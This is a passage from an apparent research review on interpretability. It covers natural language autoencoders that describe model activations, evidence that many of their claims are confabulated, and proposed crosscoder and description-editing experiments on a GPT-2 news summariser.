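Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reached similar conclusions with different methods. In the four released NLAs, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, 7.4% of the claims were supported, close to the 7.6% above. When they retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults rose along with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96), although any two quantities that climb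 steadily during training will correlate.

The descriptions were still useful. A second language model that saw only the description correctly answered about 80% of questions on the original text's topic, tense or sentiment. Checking claims against the text is also an imperfect test, because a true claim about what the model is inferring might have no basis in the text.

Lek and colleagues also found a mathematical reason for the reward to overlook true information. The reconstructor makes one guess, and for activations of length 1 the lowest average error it can achieve is

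2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of all activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "left or right" rules out half the options, but left and right average to zero, as all four do. The error stays at 2, so the verbaliser gets no credit for a true and informative statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation, and there the extra information helps. On three models it kept most of the gain in usefulness while unsupported claims grew less.

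*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, which changes a single claim in a description by altering one token. The change rotated the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation, an error large enough to hide the effect of one false statement. The paper concludes that the reconstruction tracks "wording, not truth". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim whose content is false. The reconstruction test measures only whether a description is sufficient to recover the activation, not whether it is faithful to what the activation does in the model, a distinction drawn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

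Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this. They acknowledge that many specific claims are false, and advise readers to look for themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. In their tests, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was too noisy to verify any single claim. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas the later studies, which used smaller models and different judges, found that truthfulness declined. They present NLAs as a source of hypotheses for other methods to check. The objection doesn't apply to their editing experiments, which are one such check. If editing a description changes the behaviour as predicted, and a random edit doesn't, the evidence no longer depends on how well the activation was reconstructed.

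### What these methods would show in a summariser

None of these studies inspected a model fine-tuned to summarise. The closest result is the feature for summarisation instructions in Gemma 2 2B. It shows that the chat model recognises a request for a summary, but not how the model chooses what to include.

A crosscoder for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 would take little compute to train. With 32 features for each of the 768 dimensions and separate encoders and decoders for the two models, it would have about 75 million weights, fewer than GPT-2 itself. Judging by the chat models, many of the new features would probably respond to the "TL;DR:" that opens the summary, to the clipped style of news highlights, and to the point where the summary should end. A feature for importance would instead respond to the sentence the model goes on to summarise, whatever its subject or position in the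 article, and removing the feature would change what the summary leads with. If the base model already has such a feature, it would count as shared, and anyone looking only at the new features would miss it.

Delta-Crosscoder suits a summariser better in one respect, because news summarisation is a fairly narrow task. But that narrowness also means its strongest features would probably be dominated by the constant "news summary" shift, which ADL could find with less effort. Researchers would need to look past those features for any whose strength varies within an article.

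Written descriptions are harder to use here. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study, and the smallest model with an NLA in this work has 7 billion parameters. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that summarises poorly would be unlikely to describe its own activations well. In a larger summariser, a description of the activation at the end of the article might name the main event. But the verbaliser's own training began with summarising texts, so it might be selecting that event, by its own standard of importance, from several that the activation contains. An activation oracle asked which event matters most would have the same problem, and the question would also prompt it to pick one.

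The editing experiment can get around this problem. A researcher could take the paired articles about a bridge closure and a school fair, edit the description of the bridge article to make the fair the main event, and steer the summariser with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. If the summary then led with the fair, and random vectors of the same length had no such effect, the activation would hold something that the summariser uses to choose its subject. A second edit that only mentions the fair would show whether the effect came from the fair's importance or just from the word "fair".
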